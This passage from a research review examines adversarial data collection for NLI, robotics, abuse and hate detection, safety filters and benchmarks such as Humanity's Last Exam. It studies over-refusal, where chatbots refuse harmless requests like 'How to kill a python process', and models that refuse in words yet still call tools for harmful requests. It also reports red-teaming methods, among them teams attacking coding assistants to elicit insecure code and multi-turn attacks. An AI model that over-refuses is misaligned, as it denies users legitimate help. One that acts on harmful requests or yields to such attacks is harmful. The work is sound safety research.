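The researchers trained RoBERTa on WANLI, on MNLI, and on two mixtures of MNLI and ANLI. One mixture added ANLI to MNLI, and the other replaced randomly chosen MNLI examples with ANLI to keep the training set the same size. The table gives accuracy on six of the outside tests, including questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions rewritten as inference problems, and a set of pronoun puzzles.

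| Test | MNLI (393,000) | MNLI with ANLI swapped in (393,000) | MNLI plus ANLI (556,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-built diagnostic set | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| SQuAD questions | 52.7 | 68.7 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 67.3 |
| Natural Questions | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| BIG-Bench (four reasoning tasks) | 64.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 | 85.2 |

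The swap gives adversarial data their best result on out-of-domain inference tests. At equal dataset size, ANLI raised accuracy on five of the six tests, including by 16 points on the SQuAD questions and 8 on BIG-Bench. The pronoun test has only 706 examples, so its 4-point gain could be due to chance. The twenty-round study found no benefit on outside tests, but its data covered only ten paragraphs, while ANLI's writers worked from many thousands of passages.

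Adding ANLI to all of MNLI's ordinary data gave worse results on five of the six tests than replacing part of MNLI with ANLI. A model trained on ANLI alone did better than either mixture on BIG-Bench (77.1%) and HANS (80.6%), though it scored lower on the diagnostic set, at 65.7%. WANLI also worked better alone. Adding MNLI lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 82.0% on HANS and from 81.4% to 68.4% on the SQuAD questions.

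This seems to contradict the question-answering studies, where adding standard data restored the lost performance, but the difference probably lies in the tests. Standard data give a model practice on similar inputs but also reintroduce their own shortcuts, one of which HANS directly penalises. The added MNLI examples would be most likely to help on MNLI's own test set, which is not among the tests used here. How much standard data to mix in therefore depends on the inputs the system will face.

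Models trained on WANLI beat models trained on MNLI on all eight outside tests, including ANLI (41.1% against 32.4%), with about a quarter as many examples. The ANLI mixtures did better than WANLI on ANLI itself and on claims from FEVER, which was used to train ANLI's later adversary models. WANLI's hypotheses reveal less about the label than MNLI's do. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equal amount of MNLI. But WANLI has artifacts of its own. A classifier given only its premises scored 42.9%, whereas premises alone cannot predict the label in MNLI because each one appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" also predict the label in WANLI for no obvious reason. GPT-3 rarely managed to write contradictions, which make up only 15% of the data. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues could not afford to test the steps of the method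 separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing ambiguous examples and how much from GPT-3's varied writing.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers working on language models now more often select difficult examples from existing data than ask people to write them. *Rethinking Data Selection* fine-tuned large language models on subsets chosen by five measures of difficulty, and compared each with a random subset of the same size. Random selection was always competitive and often best. Training on half of a dataset gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it, so the other half must have been largely redundant. The best selection method varied with the dataset but not with the model, which makes it hard to recommend one in advance.

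*FSA-GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite for speech. The researchers trained an audio language model to use sample recordings placed in its prompt, and compared training sets of 1,000 examples each. Both sets of examples that the model had transcribed badly gave better results than a random set, whether or not the samples in the prompt were relevant. The training method may explain the difference. This study used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, so an example that the model already answers well leaves little further reward to gain. Neither study used questions written by people to fool a model, so both provide only indirect evidence about adversarial collection.

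*Adversarial Arena*, by Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, which sells AI models, comes closer to adversarial collection but has no control group. Five university teams built programs that tried to get coding assistants built by five other teams to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 9,900 of the resulting conversations raised its rate of secure code from 72.6% to 86.0%. But the researchers did not train a second copy on the same number of ordinary conversations about secure coding, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the competition. They also trained only on conversations in which the assistant wrote no vulnerable code, which excludes the attacks that succeeded in getting it to write some.

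The clearest recent comparison of datasets of about equal size comes from robotics. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had one person steer a robot arm by remote control while a second person disturbed the task, moving the fruit just before the arm grasped it or changing the instruction halfway through. "Adversarial" here refers to these disturbances, not to attempts to fool a model. The researchers fine-tuned the same robot-control model on either 80 disturbed demonstrations (96,000 video frames) or 120 undisturbed ones (90,000 frames). Half of the eight researchers work at AgiBot, the company that makes the robot they used.

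| Training data | Static scenes, pick | Static scenes, place | Disturbed scenes, pick | Disturbed scenes, place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undisturbed demonstrations | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| About 20% of the disturbed demonstrations | 50% | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| All disturbed demonstrations | 90% | 88% | 83% | 94% |

Training on a fifth of the disturbed data worked as well as or better than training on all the undisturbed data. The disturbed data also did not appear to hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The model trained on it succeeded every time when objects were near the middle of a table of normal height. The researchers ran only ten trials per task, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points mean little, but the contrast with zero is too large to be luck.

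The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disturbances, however, because the undisturbed demonstrations kept the objects near the centre of the table and the table at one height, while the disturbed ones varied both. The model trained on undisturbed data failed completely when objects lay elsewhere, even if nobody moved them. Training on demonstrations with varied positions but no disturbances might have closed much of the gap.

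The labour comparison is also generous to the disturbed data, because it leaves out the second person's time. Huang and colleagues report 45.8 milliseconds per frame for disturbed data and 46.7 for undisturbed. If the second person is present for the whole 40 seconds of each recording, the disturbed data took about 7,600 seconds of labour in total, against 4,200 for the undisturbed data. Huang and colleagues reply that the second person needs less skill and works only intermittently. Even at almost twice the labour, a method that needs a fifth of the data would take less labour overall.

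On a second robot, a smaller model trained on disturbed data grasped unsteadily when the object's height changed. The researchers suspect the model was too small to learn from such varied demonstrations. BiDAF, the weakest model in *Beat the AI*, had a similar problem with adversarial questions.

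## Detecting abuse and harm, where deployed systems meet real attackers

Some of the people whose messages an abuse detector screens are trying to get past it. They reword an insult until the filter lets it through, which is close to what paid writers do in adversarial data collection. Better performance on new adversarial examples, the narrowest of the four senses of robustness, therefore also means better performance in use. By contrast, people who ask a system about a Wikipedia passage usually want the answer and have no reason to trick it, so better scores on questions written to fool a model help them little if scores on ordinary questions fall.

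Attackers are still a minority of users, but a detector screens everyone's messages, and each false alarm gets a harmless comment removed or a harmless request refused. A fair evaluation has to count both the attacks a detector catches and the harmless messages it flags.

### Offensive messages that pass as safe

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) compared adversarial with standard collection of offensive messages. The researchers began with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Workers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. Each success earned a point with no cash value, and workers had two tries per point. The researchers retrained the classifier after every 1,000 messages, and from the second round a message had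 to get past both the original and newest versions.

The project ran for three rounds. For the control, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no model to beat. All the new messages in both groups were offensive, so for each one the researchers added nine harmless messages from a dataset of strangers chatting about their interests.

Writers working against the model swore far less. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, but in only 2.6% of the adversarial ones in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the standard messages and 9.8% of the adversarial ones in round 3. The task also got harder for the writers, whose average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in round 1 to 1.6 in round 3.

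The table compares the original classifier with the two that were each trained on all 3,000 extra messages of one kind. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Test | Wikipedia comments only | Plus standard messages | Plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages, round 1 (F1) | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
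| Adversarial messages, round 2 (F1) | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial messages, round 3 (F1) | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Standard messages (F1) | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments (F1) | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Wikipedia comments (precision) | 85.3 | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Wikipedia comments (recall) | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.1 |

The zeros are by design, as in ANLI. The gains from adversarial data are large and extend beyond the round that supplied the data. A classifier trained on only the first adversarial round scored 32.1 on the third, while one trained on the same number of standard messages scored 12.3. The third round's writers were attacking a later model.

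The adversarially trained classifier raises more false alarms. Out of 1,000 Wikipedia comments, 100 of them offensive, the original classifier would catch 82 and wrongly flag about 14 harmless ones, while the adversarially trained version would catch 86 and wrongly flag about 35. The choice of threshold may explain part of this increase. Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier on validation messages like those it was trained on, so the adversarial version is tuned for offensive messages that are hard to spot. A threshold chosen for Wikipedia might reduce the false alarms. Another likely cause is that nobody wrote harmless messages that look offensive. If the writers' messages often contain "not" and are always offensive, the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of offense.

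Whether adversarial training is worth the extra false alarms depends on how much of the abuse is evasive. Suppose a site receives 1,000 messages, ten of them abusive, and the error rates above carry over. The adversarially trained classifier would flag about 38 harmless messages, and the one trained on standard data about 20. If all ten abusive messages were written to evade detection, the adversarially trained classifier would catch six or seven and the standard one about three. If all ten were ordinary abuse like that found on Wikipedia, both would catch about eight, and the extra false alarms would bring almost no benefit.

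### Hate speech and its harmless look-alikes

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid twenty trained annotators £16 an hour to write hateful entries that a RoBERTa classifier would miss and harmless entries that it would flag. The classifier was first trained on 468,928 entries from eleven public datasets, and the researchers retrained it after each round of writing. The resulting 41,255 entries are the hate speech data on Dynabench.

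| Round | Entries | Instructions to annotators | Entries that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | Invent freely | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | Use a list of known weak points | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | Adapt real hateful posts found online | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | Adapt real posts about one assigned group | 27.7% |

From round 2 on, half the entries were copies of other entries with a small edit that reversed the label, such as changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers, so the error rate in round 1 is not strictly comparable with those in later rounds.

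One round of adversarial data did not help with later attacks. A classifier trained on the public datasets plus round 1 scored 62.9 on the round 3 test and 60.9 on round 4, no better than one trained on the public datasets alone (66.1 and 60.9). These scores average the F1 for hateful and harmless entries. Adding round 2 raised them to 77.0 and 74.8, although the classifier had not trained on either later round. In ANLI, by contrast, BERT stayed at chance on the third round until it had trained on that round's own data. The edits may explain the difference, but round 2 also introduced the list of weak points, and the study can't separate their effects.

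The researchers also ran every version on a separate test, *HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote its 3,728 short cases after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of its 29 sub-tests cover kinds of hate speech, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it. Some interviewees had complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. Perspective, a commercial detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, labelled only 15.6% of such denunciations correctly. It was correct on 3.8% of harmless sentences saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

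The classifiers in Vidgen and colleagues' project improved from 60% accuracy on HateCheck before the first round to 95% for the version that annotators faced in round 4. That version classified 93% of the harmless cases correctly, compared with 48% for Perspective. Accuracy on harmless cases had fallen to 67%, below its starting level, after round 1, in which 65% of the entries were hateful and there were no edits. It recovered once the training data contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries and many pairs of similar entries.

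HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because Vidgen worked on both projects and, as he and his colleagues point out, the list of weak points that annotators used in round 2 largely overlaps with HateCheck's sub-tests. Most of HateCheck's cases also come from templates in which a group's name is filled in. Annotators wrote similar sentences in round 2 until the researchers banned them, and these may have raised the score slightly. The dataset project had no control group writing entries without a model, and its main results include no random sample of real posts, where hate is much rarer than the 54% in this dataset.

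### A filter for injuries, and a second look at the claims

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a classifier reliable enough to use where a single failure is a catastrophe. As a harmless stand-in for such a setting, they had a language model propose the next sentence of a story and trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt.

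The first version, a DeBERTa model, learned from 166,210 story excerpts labelled by contractors. The researchers then added three batches of adversarial data:

- 1,492 excerpts that contractors wrote unaided
- 12,514 machine-written paraphrases of earlier successes
- 4,904 excerpts that contractors rewrote with software that suggested changes of wording

For every excerpt added they removed an ordinary one, so any improvement would come from the kind of data and not from the amount.

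The researchers measured robustness by how long contractors took to find a new failure. With the software, the average time rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 against the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes, but the time roughly doubled under both conditions. In the main trial, the researchers assigned contractors to classifiers at random each day without telling them which one they faced.

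Performance on ordinary stories did not change. In a test on 100,033 new excerpts, each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury. The first classifier already missed so few that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. All four also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts, because the researchers set the rejection threshold at a score of only about 0.2%. This did little harm, since the story generator could propose another sentence, and human judges rated the filtered stories nearly as good as the unfiltered ones. A forum that deleted a quarter of its harmless posts could not replace them this way.

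Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) judged the project more harshly four months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the original announcement's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted the misleading impression. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly sampled stories, and blatant failures remained. In about 40 minutes, a colleague using the software wrote an unmistakably violent passage that the classifier rated 0.10% likely to contain an injury.

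Ziegler offered several explanations. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. Many contractors found a simple tactic and reused it, and the team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were working with the software. He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Such an annotation artifact would help against the same contractors without making the filter safer elsewhere. He proposed collecting many small batches and retraining after each, which is the dynamic collection that Wallace and colleagues had tested on natural language inference.

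### Refusing harmless requests

These three studies trained small classifiers. Developers now also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, often using prompts written as attacks. For a chatbot, a false alarm means refusing a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". A programmer would ask this to stop a program, but it shares most of its words with a question about killing a snake.

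In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time when given harmless prompts that look like attacks. To reduce these refusals, the researchers added such prompts to the training data, each with a helpful answer. They sampled four answers to each prompt and kept the prompt if at least one was not a refusal, which was true of 91%. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, only about one in a thousand would be refused all four times, but 9% were. By this arithmetic, these prompts account for about half of all refusals. The method leaves them out because it has no helpful answer to train on.

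Some training methods cause more refusals of harmless queries than others. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that an existing method, Deep Alignment, often made models refuse 10% or more of these queries, while its own method kept the rate near zero. The comparison is not independent, but it suggests that these refusals are avoidable.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a survey of 21 finished models, supports the same conclusion. The rate at which the models refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate at which they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The comparison can't show what happens when a developer gives one model more attack data, because the models differ in many other ways. But it does mean that a model that often refuses may not be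 safe.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to words and phrases shared by the harmful training examples. "Inject", "drop" and "execute" may signal danger in a safety dataset, but people who work with databases use them every day. Training on harmful examples together with Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions, still produced strong over-refusal. Harmless examples built around the same trigger words worked much better, and fewer were needed. For question answering, adding ordinary data was enough to recover most of the lost performance, but here the useful addition is harmless data that resembles the attacks, which Vidgen and colleagues' label-reversing edits also supplied.

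### Attacks from new sources and in new forms

A deployed detector will meet attacks that differ from those in its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 examples, about half of them malicious. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, whereas the usual test draws its examples from the same datasets as the training data.

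The score, AUC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. It was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so misranked pairs rose from 4 to 88 in every 1,000. The gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across four language models.

The gap arises because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a detector can score well by recognising a prompt's source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap. Dinan and colleagues' training data had the same weakness, since their offensive messages came from one group of writers and many of the harmless ones from an unrelated chat dataset.

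After three rounds, workers had trouble beating the classifier with single messages. Dinan and colleagues then let them reply within a conversation, where a remark may be hurtful only because of what came before it. Workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5, even though they now faced a newer classifier that had also trained on the third round's messages.

Language models that can use tools raise a similar question, because a model may refuse in words and act anyway. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. The models called the tool on between 8% and 90% of the requests, and a third of those calls came with a written refusal. They then trained models to refuse the same requests in plain text. In the three cases where a model kept using the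 tool for harmless tasks, harmful calls became less common but did not disappear. Safety training in text can therefore carry over to actions, but this result rests on a single training run per case, and the models were tested on the same requests they were trained to refuse.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion about current models. Using 2,304 prompts, it found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. In some cases, behaviour differed on up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. Neither study used attacks that people had written against a live model, so how well adversarially collected data would carry over to tool use remains untested.

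Current attack datasets may be poorly suited to answering this question. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such datasets. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, although several participants said that a request a model refuses immediately may succeed over a longer conversation. Ten reused existing datasets, so any gaps in the originals carry over. Labeling is also difficult because what counts as harmful varies from place to place. One participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

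## Adversarial test sets as a measure of models

Kiela and colleagues doubted whether adversarial data help training in general, but they were sure that a model in the loop is useful for testing. Standard tests no longer separated good models from better ones, while a test built from a model's errors always leaves that model room to improve. But picking examples because a model fails on them also changes what the test measures. A low score may reflect a gap in ability, the quirks of one adversary, or wrong labels.

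### What a test loses when a model picks the examples

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. They apply this to both examples that people write to fool a live model and examples that a filter selects from a finished dataset.

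One objection is that a reading test should cover every skill that reading needs, but an adversarial test drops the skills that the model used to collect it already has. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, for example, questions beginning with "when" were a third as common among those that fooled BERT as among the standard ones. If a later model were worse at dates, a test made of the questions that fooled BERT would hardly show it.

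They also object that such tests reward models for being different, even when they are no better. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 20 of their 100 errors are the same. A test made of the first model's errors gives that model 0% and the second 80%. A test made of the second model's errors reverses the result. A researcher could therefore top the leaderboard by building a model that makes unusual mistakes, for example by avoiding the text used to pretrain the adversary.

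Bowman and Dahl want tests that cover the full range of a skill, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect small differences, and don't favour models with harmful social biases. They see a place, alongside an ordinary test, for contests that compare how hard it is for people to fool each of several systems. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports a similar randomised trial, in which new writers attacked four question-answering models.

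### Eighteen adversaries and four tests

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of adversary matters. The study used AFLite, which repeatedly deletes examples that are easy for simple classifiers. It applied AFLite to the validation sets of two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Eighteen pretrained transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, each served as the adversary.

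The researchers trained the simple classifiers only on training examples and deleted the validation examples that these classifiers usually labelled correctly. Separately, they fine-tuned all 18 models in the normal way and scored each on all the filtered tests. They repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering three times and averaged the results.

In most cases, the first pass of the filter removed more than half of the validation set. Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even after the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that these two datasets were harder to begin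 with, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy examples to remove.

The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the four datasets as the adversary got stronger. This may be because weak models rely on crude rules, so a filter built on a weak model keeps the examples that break those rules. A stronger adversary would get those examples right, so the filter would remove them.

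The ranking of the models changed with the adversary used to filter the test set. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries badly distorted the ranking. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the order was not consistent. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the instability may be the noise expected when every model is close to guessing. After the strongest filters, all the MNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few examples could move a model several places.

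The ranking on the full MNLI set was also uncertain, since the top six models scored within 1.2 points of one another. The top five on SNLI were within half a point. On Cosmos QA, where filtering changed the ranking less, the top six were spread over 11 points. But filtering did not reveal the differences that saturation had hidden. The 18 models' scores ranged from 60% to 91% on the full MNLI set, and the range was narrower on the filtered set.

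Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered by the same pretrained model. All but the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, ranked lower on the filtered test, usually by several places. None ranked higher. Phang and colleagues advise researchers not to measure the difficulty of an adversarial test with the adversary, the model used to filter it.

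Five people labelled each MNLI and SNLI validation example, and the datasets include only examples on which at least three agreed. Agreement was very high among the examples that the filter deleted in its first pass. It was lower among those that remained, and it fell further as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

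Examples whose labels people dispute can be useful if the scoring takes the disagreement into account. Suppose three people label an example as entailment and two as neutral. A model that gives entailment a probability of 60% and neutral 40% has matched human opinion. A model that reverses those probabilities has misjudged it only slightly, yet under accuracy scoring the first model gets full credit and the second gets none. Filtering with several different adversaries at once might make the rankings steadier, but it would not solve this problem, because disputed examples were over-represented with every adversary.

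### The same check on human-written tests

Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on data that people had written to fool a model. They trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on the Adversarial NLI validation sets. They also trained models on SQuAD and tested them on AdversarialQA, the dataset from *Beat the AI*.

On the first round of Adversarial NLI, about half the models scored at chance, while the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On the next two rounds, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary for those rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, all models scored lower as the adversary got stronger, but better models still scored higher than weaker ones.

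The pattern resembles the filtering results, but Phang and colleagues caution against strong conclusions. Only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as adversaries for these datasets, and neither was as strong as the adversaries that most disrupted the rankings in the filtering experiment. Nobody had paid to collect a large set of human-written tests against many different models, so this check could not be as thorough as the filtering experiment.

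### How label errors pile up

Writers sometimes mislabel an example, and a model that answers it correctly then appears to have been fooled. Suppose writers submit 1,000 examples, 5% of them mislabelled, and the project keeps only those that appear to fool the model. If all 50 mislabelled examples appear to fool it, and it answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, the project keeps 50 mislabelled examples and 95 correctly labelled ones. About 34% of the kept examples are then mislabelled.

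A better model makes this worse. If it is right on 99% of the correctly labelled examples, only 9.5 of them get through, and the mislabelled share rises to 50 out of 59.5, or about 84%. In general, if m is the share of submissions with wrong labels and e is the model's error rate on the rest, the mislabelled share of the kept examples is

s = m / (m + (1 − m)e)

If human checkers catch a fraction c of the wrong labels, m(1 − c) replaces m in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. The table uses m = 5% and assumes that checkers never reject a good example.

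| Adversary's accuracy on correctly labelled examples | Mislabelled share, no checking | Mislabelled share, checkers catch 90% of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 2% |
| 90% | 34% | 5% |
| 95% | 51% | 10% |
| 99% | 84% | 34% |

Checking labels helps a great deal, but as models improve, the same quality of checking leaves a larger share of wrong labels. If the adversary is right 90% of the time, checkers who catch nine out of ten wrong labels keep that share at 5%. If the adversary is right 99% of the time, they would have to catch 99 out of 100 to keep it there. Two checkers who each miss a tenth of the errors could do this together if their misses were independent. That is unlikely, since an error subtle enough for one expert to miss will often be missed by another.

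Wrong labels also limit the score, because even a perfect model is marked wrong on every mislabelled example. On the unchecked test in the last row, it could score no more than 16%. A reader who didn't know about the wrong labels would conclude that the model was very bad at the task.

The assumption that every mislabelled example fools the model is too pessimistic, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer. The fixed 5% may be too optimistic, because writers who are paid for fooling the model have more reason to submit doubtful examples as honest successes get rarer.

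### An exam screened against frontier models

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known recent adversarial test set. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because leading models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing tests. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

The organisers tried every question on several leading models before reviewers saw it. Every model had to answer an exact-answer question incorrectly, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for lucky guesses. If five models guess at random among five options, all five are wrong only 33% of the time, but at least four are wrong 74% of the time. Requiring every model to fail would therefore reject most of the multiple-choice questions that were beyond the models.

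About 13,000 of the expert writers' roughly 70,000 attempts passed the screen and went to expert reviewers. If, for illustration, 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those passed, they would number 3,500 and make up 27% of the questions sent for review. Catching them would depend on the reviewers, who did not have to verify the full solution to a question if that would take more than five minutes.

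Audits then found many disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The organisers' own audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers to the public questions. For the health-related subset, they report rates of 18% and 25%. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis of the published literature to check the chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported, and it released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The organisers had offered a bounty for error reports after the release, and they later set up HLE-Rolling, a version they continue to update.

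*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of corrections. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. Outside experts judged each of the 2,500 questions and its answer, several strong models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections affect only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring.

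One of the wrong answers concerned a patient whose oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, was completely paralysed. The reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem, but the corrected answer was the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Another question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece, and what fraction of drafts is accepted when both models are the same. The reference answer was "less than 1" because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

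The table gives percent accuracy on the text-only questions, before and after correction. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
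| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

These scores date from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Corrections raised scores by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. For five of the six models, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives 26%, which suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer.

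By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unchanged questions right and Grok 4.1 Fast about 24%, well below their scores on the corrected questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 48% on both. Once corrected, the faulty questions were no harder than the rest, and for some models they were much easier. This is what one would expect if many of them had passed the screen because the answer key was wrong.

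These gains may be slightly overstated, because the corrected answers could lean towards the answers models tend to produce. Experts made the final decisions, but models proposed some of the repairs, and their attempts at the questions were part of the evidence. A corrected answer key written without help from models would be a fairer basis for the last column.

Reviewers also could not settle the answers to 689 questions, so nobody knows what a perfect model would score on the full exam. In physics, engineering and the humanities, these made up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that did not pass unchanged. In mathematics and biology, reviewers could usually decide, and more than a third of the answers were wrong.

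Zhai and colleagues also found that when they repaired badly worded questions, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 points on average, depending on the model. Unusually low confidence might therefore help checkers find faulty questions, though a hard question would lower confidence too.

### What a low score says about ability

On the original exam, GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's o1 less than 10%. These scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the uncorrected questions, so the launch scores were by then badly out of date as evidence of what language models can't do.

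In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against treating old adversarial results as evidence about current models. His example is a 2017 study that added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The best system it tested had an F1 of 39 on the harder of its two sets. XLNet, from 2019, reached 69 on the same set, but later papers kept citing the original result as though it described current models. In a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one set of pronoun puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later DeBERTa scored 96%.

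Bowman also argues that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will do badly on it too. One could likewise build a test on which a careful person scores zero, by collecting enough ambiguous examples on which that person disagrees with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He found papers that cited Adversarial NLI as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that its writers had chosen the examples to make a model fail.

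A 2026 model that gets 78% of Adversarial NLI right has solved many problems that RoBERTa could not, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for the scores of models that played no part in the collection. But Bowman is right that nobody can convert the figure into a success rate on ordinary text. He treats comparisons between models as a separate question, and the exam offers more encouraging evidence on it. The six models in the table rank in the same order before and after the corrections, although their scores rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points.

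### The reply that saturated tests measure nothing

Supporters of adversarial tests answer that ordinary tests are worse, because a test that every good model passes can't show which of them is best, however well it covers the skill. SuperGLUE asked researchers to suggest tasks in 2019 and rejected most of them because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. It kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly, and by 2021 models had effectively saturated all eight.

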